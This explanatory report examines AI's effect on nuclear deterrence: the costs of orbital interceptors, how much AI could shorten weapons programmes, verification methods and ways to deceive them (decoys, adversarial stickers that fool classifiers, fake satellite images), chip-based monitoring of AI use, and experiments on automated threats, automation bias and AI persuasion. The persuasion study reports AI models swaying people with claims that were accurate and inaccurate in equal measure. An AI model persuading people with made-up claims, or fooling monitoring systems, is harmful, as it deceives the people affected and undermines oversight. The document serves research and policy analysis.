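A tenfold reduction would also be hard to reach. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing and launching what they sell. If AI made all the research, sales and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach a tenfold reduction, the companies would also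 have to cut production and launch costs by 68 to 80 per cent.

Pimpale argues that production costs also include a lot of office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and qualification testing, which are spread over few units. Defence contractors also spend heavily on paperwork and staff with security clearances. This is a good reason to expect AI to bring large savings on specialised equipment made in small numbers. An order for thousands of identical interceptors would already spread the design cost over many units, so AI would save proportionately less.

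His example also pairs each missile with one interceptor. An orbital defence would need 248 interceptors for each missile added to the Chinese field, according to the formula given earlier, because most interceptors are out of range at any moment.

| Assumed cost of an interceptor in orbit | Cost of countering one more missile, 190-second burn | Same, 100-second burn |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million, CBO's average | $5.5 billion | $26 billion |
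| $4.3 million: $1.3 million to build, the rest for launch at today's prices | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| $1.7 million: the same, with launch at $500 per kilogram | $410 million | $2 billion |
| $0.5 million: building costs cut tenfold again | $120 million | $580 million |

*Calculated from figures in Lair and colleagues, with a release time of 30 seconds and interceptors that travel at 4 km/s. The defender would also have to replace about a fifth of the satellites every year.*

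The second row shows what the defender would pay after a very deep cut in manufacturing costs. Lair and colleagues chose $1.3 million as an extreme low estimate and doubt that anyone will achieve it. At that price, launch makes up about 70 per cent of the total, so better design software would soon stop reducing the total by much. The defender's cost comes close to what a missile and its silo might plausibly cost only in the last row, and a faster-burning missile would cancel most of that saving.

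A defender that only wanted to stop the missiles that survived its first strike would not have to add interceptors more cheaply than its rivals could add missiles. At CBO's average price, the first 7,800 interceptors would cost about $170 billion. A tenfold price cut would reduce that to $17 billion, which the United States could easily afford. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space, which would cost $220 billion at the reduced price and about $44 billion a year to replace. AI could therefore make a large shield affordable for the leader even if adding missiles remained cheaper.

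### Factories, tests and rockets

Launch capacity, as well as money, limits how quickly a state could build such a shield. The 27,319 interceptors needed against the Chinese field would weigh about 19,500 tonnes and require more than 1,100 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX made about 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025 for all its customers, and at that rate the job would take nearly seven years. The first satellites would fall out of orbit after five years, so the constellation would never be complete. A much larger rocket such as Starship, which SpaceX is developing, could remove this obstacle if it proves reliable and enough flights are available.

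Manufacturing capacity is a second limit. Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) quotes CBO's view that the timetable depends on whether industry can produce enough interceptors and radars, particularly the kinds used up or destroyed in the Iran war. An AI system could plan a new production line quickly, but someone would still have to build it, and suppliers would have to find the rocket fuel, sensors and skilled workers.

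Testing may be the hardest stage to shorten. Pimpale accepts that however capable AI becomes, research eventually has to wait for experiments. If a ten-year weapons project consisted of six years of design and four of building and testing, AI that did the design ten times faster would reduce the total to 4.6 years, and AI that did it instantly would reduce it to four. Simulations could replace some tests, but a state relying on an interceptor to protect its cities would probably want to see it hit a real target first.

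### Slow and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff lasting a decade or more, rivals would see new capabilities appear one at a time and could respond to each. A fast takeoff might take months, and a state could gain many years' worth of weapons designs before its rivals had replaced one submarine.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, describe the problem as two clocks, one for science and one for defence programmes, that used to run together. They wrote the paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. The class will serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years.

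They give two examples of how far AI has already sped up science. At the rate of progress before 2016, predictions of how proteins fold would not have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional methods, a speedup that better hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045.

Both examples involve computation, however, and neither shows that AI can build a submarine or a satellite any faster. Generous and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. Their argument is strongest for threats that consist mostly of software or ideas, such as a new way to break codes or recognise a submarine's sound.

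A fast takeoff would speed up some routes to a disarming strike more than others. Cyberattacks could improve within weeks, and analysis of existing satellite images almost as quickly. A missile shield in space would still be delayed by the need for factories and rockets, unless AI could also run machines that built more machines. Pimpale's forecast does not assume that it could. He estimates that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival.

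*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would mainly give their owner time, and that how useful this time is depends on whether the owner has its own AI. On this view, China could probably use the time to rebuild its deterrent, while Russia has large forces but almost no ability to compete in AI. Smaller nuclear states would be the easiest to disarm. The essay gives no calculations. Russia might also obtain Chinese models or use ones that anyone can download, but a state that cannot develop new countermeasures will have to rely on those it already has.

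Generous and colleagues recommend that the United States prepare a wide variety of weapons that do not share weaknesses, including designs it once developed but never deployed. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race. A state behind in AI would have even more reason to diversify, since it could not tell which of its weapons a rival might learn to defeat. It might therefore accept a limit on warhead numbers more readily than a ban on new delivery systems.

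## Technical studies of verification

A limit on warheads reassures a rival only if the rival can check it. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each make 18 on-site inspections a year, but the inspections ended well before the treaty lapsed. AI might make a new agreement easier to reach if it could do some of the inspectors' work remotely. This work includes counting launchers, confirming that an object is a warhead, tracking the warhead until it is dismantled, and looking for undeclared weapons or material. AI has so far helped most with counting launchers, which was already the easiest of these tasks.

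### Counting launchers from space

In *Inspections without Inspectors*, a Federation of American Scientists study, Morić and Korda (2025) propose replacing site visits with cooperative satellite monitoring. Each state would declare its launchers and then expose them when the other side's satellites passed overhead. It might, for example, open a silo door or paint a code on a bomber's wings.

New silos are hard to hide. Digging a single American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, independent analysts using satellite images took two months to reveal hundreds of new silos in northern China. Aircraft and mobile launchers need more frequent checks, which software can make much less laborious. Morić and Korda show an algorithm that detects and classifies aircraft in radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base.

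A demonstration at one base is weak evidence of how such software would perform across a country. In 2017, University of Missouri researchers used a neural network to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. People using it finished the search in 42 minutes instead of about 60 hours, with about 90 per cent accuracy either way. But those sites stayed in one place and had a distinctive layout, whereas launchers move, and a cheating state would try to fool the software.

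A state could try to deceive satellite monitoring in several ways. An inflatable dummy could make an empty silo look loaded. Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps in a commercial image of a submarine with open hatches were missiles or protective seals, though American spy satellites capture about three times as much detail. A state could also load a silo between satellite passes, but loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so frequent passes would probably catch it. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns of tricks aimed at the AI. Researchers have made an image classifier misread a street sign by putting stickers on the sign, and similar changes might make an AI classify a military vehicle as a delivery truck.

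Satellites could count the warheads on a missile if its owner removed the nose cone, but could not distinguish real warheads from dummies. The count would still give an upper limit on the number of real warheads, and a state has little reason to pass off a dummy as a warhead.

Remote monitoring already gives some reassurance. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. It could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024.

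### How many sites to inspect

Suppose a state declares what it keeps at each of 500 sites, and 10 of the declarations are false. Inspectors who visit 50 sites at random have about a 65 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the 10 falsely declared sites. The chance that the first falsely declared site is outside their sample is 450/500, the chance that the second is also outside it is 449/499, and so on. Multiplying all ten fractions gives about a 35 per cent chance of missing all 10 sites.

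| Sites inspected, out of 500 | Chance of finding at least one of 10 false declarations | Chance of finding a single false declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 31% | 4% |
| 50 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 20% |
| 250 | 99.9% | 50% |

AI could improve these odds by picking out sites with unusual traffic or construction. If each false site had an independent 50 per cent chance of appearing among the 50 most suspicious, inspectors who visited those 50 would almost certainly find at least one. But a cheater who knew which signs the software used could make all ten false sites look ordinary, and the same 50 visits would find nothing. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing half of their 50 visits at random from all the sites, which would still give them about a 40 per cent chance of finding a false site.

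These figures apply only to declared sites. Inspectors could visit all 500 and still learn nothing about any secret bunker the state had.

### Recognising a warhead without learning its design

Inspectors can sometimes identify a weapon from a simple measurement. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked similar from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

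Confirming that an object is a real warhead is harder, because the most informative measurements would reveal its design. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains that states keep the amounts and isotopes of a warhead's materials secret. Many experts believe the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing them, and governments fear that disclosure could weaken their deterrent.

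A Princeton-led team proposed a way round this in 2014. Inspectors would fire neutrons through two objects: a warhead they trusted, perhaps because they had picked it at random from a deployed missile, and the one they wanted to check. The host would secretly preload each detector so that a real warhead brought the total to an agreed number, say 1,000. If a detector would normally record 300 neutrons, the host would start it at 700. If the objects matched, the inspectors would see about 1,000 on every detector and learn nothing else about the warheads. The inspectors would also choose at random which set of detectors to use with which object. A host that had rigged one set to suit a fake would escape detection half the time in one round, but only 3 per cent of the time in five rounds.

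*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports progress on a related method that measures how long neutrons take to reach a detector, which gives information about isotopes. Analogue circuits release only an agreed part of the result. When researchers compared a fake made of depleted uranium with an object made of highly enriched uranium, the method rejected the fake with high confidence. It still needs tests on objects more like real warheads.

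The choice of analogue circuits shows why AI may be of limited use in verification. Inspectors cannot fully examine a modern digital chip, whose parts are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so either side might suspect that the other had hidden something in it. A neural network would worsen the problem because it would have to be trained on measurements of real warheads. One possible remedy is to run the network on encrypted measurements. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) cites work on this approach. Encryption would hide the measurements, but both sides would still have to trust the training data and the equipment.

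A similar difficulty arises with weapons tests. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses machine learning to estimate the size of very small nuclear tests from gamma rays. It suggests limiting the yield of such tests to the equivalent of about one gram of TNT, which would make them useless for designing new warheads, at least for states with little weapons expertise. The estimates would improve if inspectors knew how much plutonium the test used and what kind of vessel contained it, but a weapons laboratory may not want to share that information.

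### Following a warhead until it is gone

Even if the test at the door of a dismantling plant were perfect, the host could still swap the warhead for a fake inside. Inspectors would need seals, cameras and tags to follow the warhead, and would have to check everything that left the building. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*, no state has yet tried to prove to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled a warhead. South Africa took its bombs apart before inspectors arrived, so they had to work from its records and the remaining uranium.

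Cryptography can make records harder to falsify. A state could record each warhead's location and whether it was intact, then give its rival a coded fingerprint of each entry. The fingerprint would reveal nothing by itself. If inspectors later asked about a warhead, the state would have to produce an entry that matched the fingerprint, so it could not rewrite its records without being detected, though it could still have entered false information at the start.

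AI could help more with watching storage sites. Comparing radar images from successive satellite passes can reveal vehicle tracks that are invisible in ordinary photographs. Morić and Korda suggest covering access roads with compacted sand, which shows tracks clearly, or laying chains across the roads that a truck would shift. Concrete blocks in front of the bunkers would force the host to bring in heavy equipment before it could move anything. Software would alert inspectors to changes.

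The software might alert inspectors too often. Suppose it checks 100 sites every day, detects 90 per cent of weapon removals and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks. If the host secretly removed weapons twice a year, inspectors would receive about 365 false alarms a year and one or two real ones. Morić and Korda propose banning undeclared traffic by large vehicles at these sites, which would give inspectors a reason to ask about any truck they detected. The ban might do as much as better software to make the alarms useful.

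A state can also offer evidence without waiting for a treaty. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes how a government could prove its own compliance using open data and widely available monitoring tools. This would suit a state that wanted credit for taking missiles off alert, though a rival would still wonder what the state had chosen not to show.

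### Looking for what nobody declared

Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, write that inspectors would have to find secret uranium mines, secret production of weapons material, and secret sites for making or storing weapons. International inspectors now use tips from national intelligence agencies, along with their own more limited information, to identify suspicious sites and investigate them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, notes that they investigate much more often in countries that have signed an Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes such visits politically easier.

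AI could produce more tips by combining satellite images with trade records, scientific papers and other public sources. But inspectors would still have to investigate those tips, and they would need permission to enter the sites. A state could also flood public sources with convincing false information. Vaynman expects fake satellite images to waste analysts' time even when analysts can identify the fakes, because they would have to check many real images too.

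Morić and Korda argue that a hidden stockpile would have to be fairly large to have military value, and would therefore need secure bunkers and several layers of fencing, which are recognisable in satellite images. They cite commercial images of a nuclear storage site under construction in Belarus. Their argument is reasonable while each side has more than a thousand deployed warheads, but a state could hide five warheads in an ordinary building.

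Weapons material is even easier to hide. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates Russia's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 680 tonnes, give or take 120. At 25 kilograms a bomb, the 120-tonne margin of error would be enough for 4,800 bombs. AI could help check old production records for inconsistencies, but it could not recover measurements nobody made at the time.

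Verification needs to be more certain as arsenals approach zero. If two rivals each keep 1,000 warheads and one hides another 10, the balance hardly changes, but hiding 10 when both are supposed to have none gives the cheater a nuclear monopoly.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has hidden a few warheads, and a search would find them 65 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. A search that would find them 95 per cent of the time would reduce it to about 1 per cent. A government with 1,000 warheads might accept an 8 per cent risk, but one about to dismantle its last warhead might refuse even a 1 per cent risk. Better monitoring is therefore more likely to help states agree on caps and partial cuts than on complete disarmament.

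### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

The information that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also help a rival attack that state. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's 2020 article "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" centres on this problem. As Vaynman explains their argument, each state must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it gains a military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states will not sign, even if an agreement would spare both an arms race.

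Suppose inspectors need at least 40 visits a year to catch a violation, and the host can safely allow up to 60. The two sides can agree on any number in that range. AI then lets the inspectors learn more from each visit, so they need only 20. But it also helps them work out how to attack the host's forces, so the host can safely allow only 10. No number of visits is now acceptable to both sides, even though monitoring has improved.

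This could happen with mobile launchers. To count them, a rival needs to see them at their bases. But each image of a launcher that its owner has identified can also be used to train software that could find the same launcher on patrol. The owner could spoil those images by disguising its launchers during the count, but that would look like cheating.

An AI lead would make the problem worse for the weaker side. Two states might allow each other the same access, but the one with better AI would learn more from it. The weaker state might not even know what it had to hide, since its rival could combine an apparently harmless detail with other intelligence. The leading state could try to reassure the weaker one by showing how its software worked, but this would expose its own secrets, and even the developers of a neural network often cannot explain its results.

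Vaynman judged in 2021 that AI would make agreements less likely overall, although she expected small satellites to make them more likely. A state can use satellites without its rival's permission, so an agreement that relies on them creates no new opportunity to spy. AI that analysed only satellite images would share this advantage. AI has become much more capable since 2021, which strengthens both the case for using it as a monitor and the reasons to fear it.

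Her exception for satellites is weaker than it looks, because agreements that rely on satellites usually forbid states to hide treaty-limited weapons from them. The nets and decoys that protect mobile launchers from attack might break that rule. Morić and Korda offer a sensible compromise, in which launchers would carry visible markings at their bases but could remove or conceal them on patrol. Limits can also be placed on what is revealed by equipment that the host allows on its territory. For instance, a camera at a garrison could release its pictures a day late, when they would still help with the count but no longer show where a launcher was. Vaynman adds that well-known or even outdated technology can be better for inspections, because both sides understand what it can detect.

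### Promises about AI itself

A state might also want a promise that its rival will not use AI to find its submarines or disable its command network. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a way to verify some promises about AI. Each advanced AI chip would contain a separate processor, protected by tamper-resistant packaging, that could report what the chip had done and restrict what it could do. Rivals could design this processor together, or each could supply its own, and the chip would shut down if the two processors disagreed.

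Inspectors would have to watch the factories, track the chips and take some apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every 1,000. This would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one altered device if someone had tampered with 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if they had tampered with one. Aarne and Petrie accept that one altered device might be enough to steal a powerful model. The system would also have to account for powerful chips made without the processor.

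Even a perfectly secure chip can enforce a promise only if the promise refers to something the chip can measure.

| Promise | What inspectors could measure | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train a model above a certain size | How much computation the registered chips performed | A small model built to recognise missile launchers |
| Not to use AI to track nuclear forces | Which programs and data the registered chips used | Work on other chips, or civilian software put to military use |
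| Not to build a system that could disarm a rival | Numbers of interceptors, radar satellites and seabed sensors | Cyberattacks, or better analysis of data the state already has |

*Illustrative promises, not treaty proposals.*

The first promise is the easiest to check, but it has the weakest connection to nuclear deterrence. The threatened state wants the second promise, but it is hard to check because a program that follows trucks after an earthquake could also follow missile launchers in a crisis, and the chip would perform much the same calculations. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of unregistered computing to escape their system without undermining control of the most powerful models, but specialised targeting software might need only that small amount. The third promise is closest to traditional arms control, and satellites could check much of it without anyone inspecting the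 chips.

Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement that distinguished the two Soviet missiles. No agreed test can yet show in advance what a model will do. An article in War on the Rocks adds that the conflict between transparency and security is worst where permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building, as they often would in a data centre.

### Marking military AI

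In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread through the whole economy. They reject an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. States let that agency into nuclear power plants because inspecting a plant reveals little about a country's armed forces, but inspecting an advanced AI model could reveal both military plans and commercial secrets.

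They propose that states make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. Long-range missiles and space rockets were much alike until governments chose to put the missiles in remote underground silos and leave the rockets above ground. Military AI could similarly be required to run on distinctive chips or isolated networks, or to carry a digital watermark. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set these requirements and sell its technology only to buyers that complied. Companies might join to keep government customers, much as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

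Watermarking would solve only part of the problem for a state worried about its deterrent. A watermark could identify a system as military without showing whether it was searching for tanks or missile submarines. A state building a secret targeting system could also leave the watermark out, and inspectors would again have to search for an undeclared system.

Perry World House (2026) is more hopeful about agreements that cover only AI's role in nuclear forces. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, and that negotiators could refer to commercial testing standards that are already partly public. Such agreements would be better suited to limiting how a state uses AI in its own nuclear command than to proving that it is not using AI against another state's.

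Vaynman and Volpe also say that their cartel would work only if no member could keep a secret lead for long, cheating brought little advantage, being first to AGI did not let a state eliminate its rivals, and the rules did not expose companies' secrets. They assume that the United States and China will stay roughly level. If one of them gained a lead large enough to threaten the other's nuclear forces, these conditions would fail just when the weaker state most needed reassurance.

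## Experiments on people: automated threats, machine advice and persuasion

A state that wants a nuclear concession needs the rival's leaders to believe a threat or accept an argument, however good its AI is. Researchers cannot experiment on leaders in a real nuclear crisis, so they have tested how members of parliament (MPs), army cadets and ordinary citizens respond to automated nuclear threats, advice from AI and attempts by AI to persuade them.

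### Threats that a computer would carry out

Besides leaving something to chance, leaders can make a nuclear threat more believable by giving up their ability to back down. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve or crash. Letting a computer decide whether to launch might have the same effect, since a program follows its instructions even when the result would be suicidal. The Soviet Perimeter system partly automated the launch decision, but its purpose was retaliation.

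In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation could also help an aggressor. They asked members of the British public and MPs to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would give the order to fire, and in the other, Russian AI would launch automatically when its sensors detected NATO's attack. In both, British and American intelligence has confirmed that the threat is real. Members of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order.

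| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear change (about 39% either way) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No clear change | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear change |

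*From Schwartz and Horowitz.*

In the first public sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. With about 400 people in each group, the true difference is probably between 4 and 14 points. For the second sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The effect of automation on support for crossing the line was then too small to distinguish from chance, so the first result may have been partly due to the wording.

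Automation made the MPs less willing to defy Russia but did not make them think Russia was more likely to fire, which is puzzling. The nine-point drop amounts to about ten MPs, and its p-value of 0.02 implies a true effect of about 1 to 17 points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they faced a machine that nobody could reason with. MPs may also have thought a computer would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

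An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), includes a vaguer Russian warning that does not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, an explicit nuclear threat reduced MPs' support for crossing the line by 0.39 points, and automating the threat reduced it by only another 0.18. Explicit threats also increased public support for military spending and made the public less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, which suggests that threatening a nuclear state may make it harder to obtain disarmament.

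Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that most people did not change their view. Between 42 and 47 per cent of the first public sample supported crossing the line whichever version they read. A shift of nine points could decide a close vote in parliament, but it would not persuade a firmly opposed government. In the earlier bargaining example, a state told to disarm would tolerate a 60 per cent risk of nuclear war. The MPs' estimate of 39 per cent is well below that, and adding the public's 12 points would raise it only to 51 per cent.

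### Bluffing about automation

Survey respondents were also told that the automated system was switched on, which real leaders would doubt. If such systems make threats more effective, a state can gain by falsely claiming to have one, without risking an accidental war, so its rivals should expect bluffs. A state that did have one could not easily prove it by publishing the code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The claim is also harder to believe because many leaders would be reluctant to give up control over such a decision.

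Schwartz and Horowitz think a state could overcome some of this doubt by demonstrating the system or staking its leader's reputation on a public statement. An autocrat who distrusts his own generals might be especially believable. They add that even a modest chance that the system exists could worry the target. But the effect would presumably shrink with that chance. If automation adds 12 points to the perceived risk when the target is sure of it, it might add only about 4 when the target gives the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true.

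An automated threat does not require an AI lead. Sensors and fixed rules would be enough, so a weaker state could use the same device to resist an ultimatum. Automated threats are also better suited to deterring an attack than to forcing a rival to disarm, because radar can detect a missile launch but no sensor could confirm that a rival had dismantled its last warhead.

### Advice from a machine

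Even if humans still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, they may rely on AI to assess whether an attack has begun or whether their own first strike would work. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system that is more reliable than one's own judgement. Either tendency can lead to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated identification system of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

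In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

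People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people who did the same task in the earlier survey and were also 25 or under and had attended university. The analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the survey respondents did so in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong,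 the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the survey respondents (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill in practice rounds.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, because the 516 rounds counted in the study seem to include those in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch. That count is close to the expected total of easier rounds with AI advice, which is about 520 (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds).

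The results suggest that training might protect officers from automation bias, but they do not prove it. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's 52 per cent. The statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In a nuclear crisis, a leader might also be told that a system had been extensively tested, even though nobody had been able to test it in a nuclear war.

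Leaders would have more time than the cadets but no picture guide to check. The president in Lalwani's example might believe an AI's mistaken claim to have located all of China's nuclear weapons, and order a strike that left China able to retaliate. China's leaders might believe a false AI warning that such a strike had begun.

Advisers can catch such mistakes if they judge the evidence separately. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that a computer warning of American missiles was false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. If three officers each accepted 8 per cent of false warnings and judged independently, all three would accept the same false warning only about once in 2,000 times. If the second and third followed the first, all three would accept 8 per cent of false warnings.

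### AI that out-argues people

A state could also use AI to persuade its rival's leaders or voters that they would be better off with fewer weapons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

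| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

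*From Hackenburg and colleagues.*

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

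AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 factual claims, compared with 12 for the limited AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were poor at telling which partners, AI or human, were making things up.

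The participants were strangers typing alone. They spent a median of 14 minutes in the policy experiments and had at most £1 to give away in the charity experiment. A head of government has staff who can check 37 claims and their own AI to help answer them. AI's advantage was smaller among people who knew more about the topic (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. More information would also do little to solve the commitment problem.

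Institutions make persuasion harder still. After talking to AI, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it. If AI did as well with each of five ministers who opposed cutting the arsenal, it would win over at least three about 46 per cent of the time, but all five less than 3 per cent of the time. A government in which every minister has a veto is therefore much harder to persuade than one that decides by majority or obeys one leader.

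AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. South Africa took more than a year to dismantle six bombs, so a government persuaded to disarm would have time to change its mind. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but a foreign power would need continued access to the people it wanted to persuade.

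Voters would be easier to reach than ministers, at least in a democracy. China could block an American chatbot more easily than Britain could block a Chinese one, so mass persuasion might threaten democratic nuclear states more than it would help disarm autocratic ones. Fearon worried about blackmail or long-term manipulation of the few people who control an arsenal, which none of these experiments tested.

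### From survey answers to crisis decisions

A survey scenario, or vignette, lets researchers change one detail and measure the result, which they cannot do in a real crisis. But respondents answer alone, within minutes, and lose nothing if they are wrong, whereas leaders argue with advisers, receive conflicting intelligence and can try to negotiate before they choose. The Estonia experiment is therefore better evidence that automation can frighten people than of how much it would change a government's decision.

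Surveying politicians solves only part of this problem. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public almost always reacted in the same direction, and usually to a similar degree. Yet the MPs in their own study differed from the public on whether automation made the threat more believable. Few MPs are nuclear specialists, and fewer still would advise a prime minister in a crisis. All the respondents were British, so their answers may be a poor guide to how Russian, Chinese or North Korean leaders would react. The demand also concerned Estonia, not Britain's own weapons. Horowitz co-wrote every study of automated threats and machine advice described above, so replication by other researchers would be valuable.

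War games can reproduce more of a crisis, because players work in teams and face an opponent. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz describe games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from several countries. Many players who could hack the other side's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The players knew that nobody would die, which may have made them more reckless than real leaders, but they also did not have to fear that a real attack might be minutes away.

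## Simulated nuclear crises played by language models

War games with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play the leaders. A model can play through the same crisis many times against an opponent that responds, and it can write down its reasons at every turn. Its choices may not resemble a government's, and they are more useful as evidence of the advice a government might get from its own AI.

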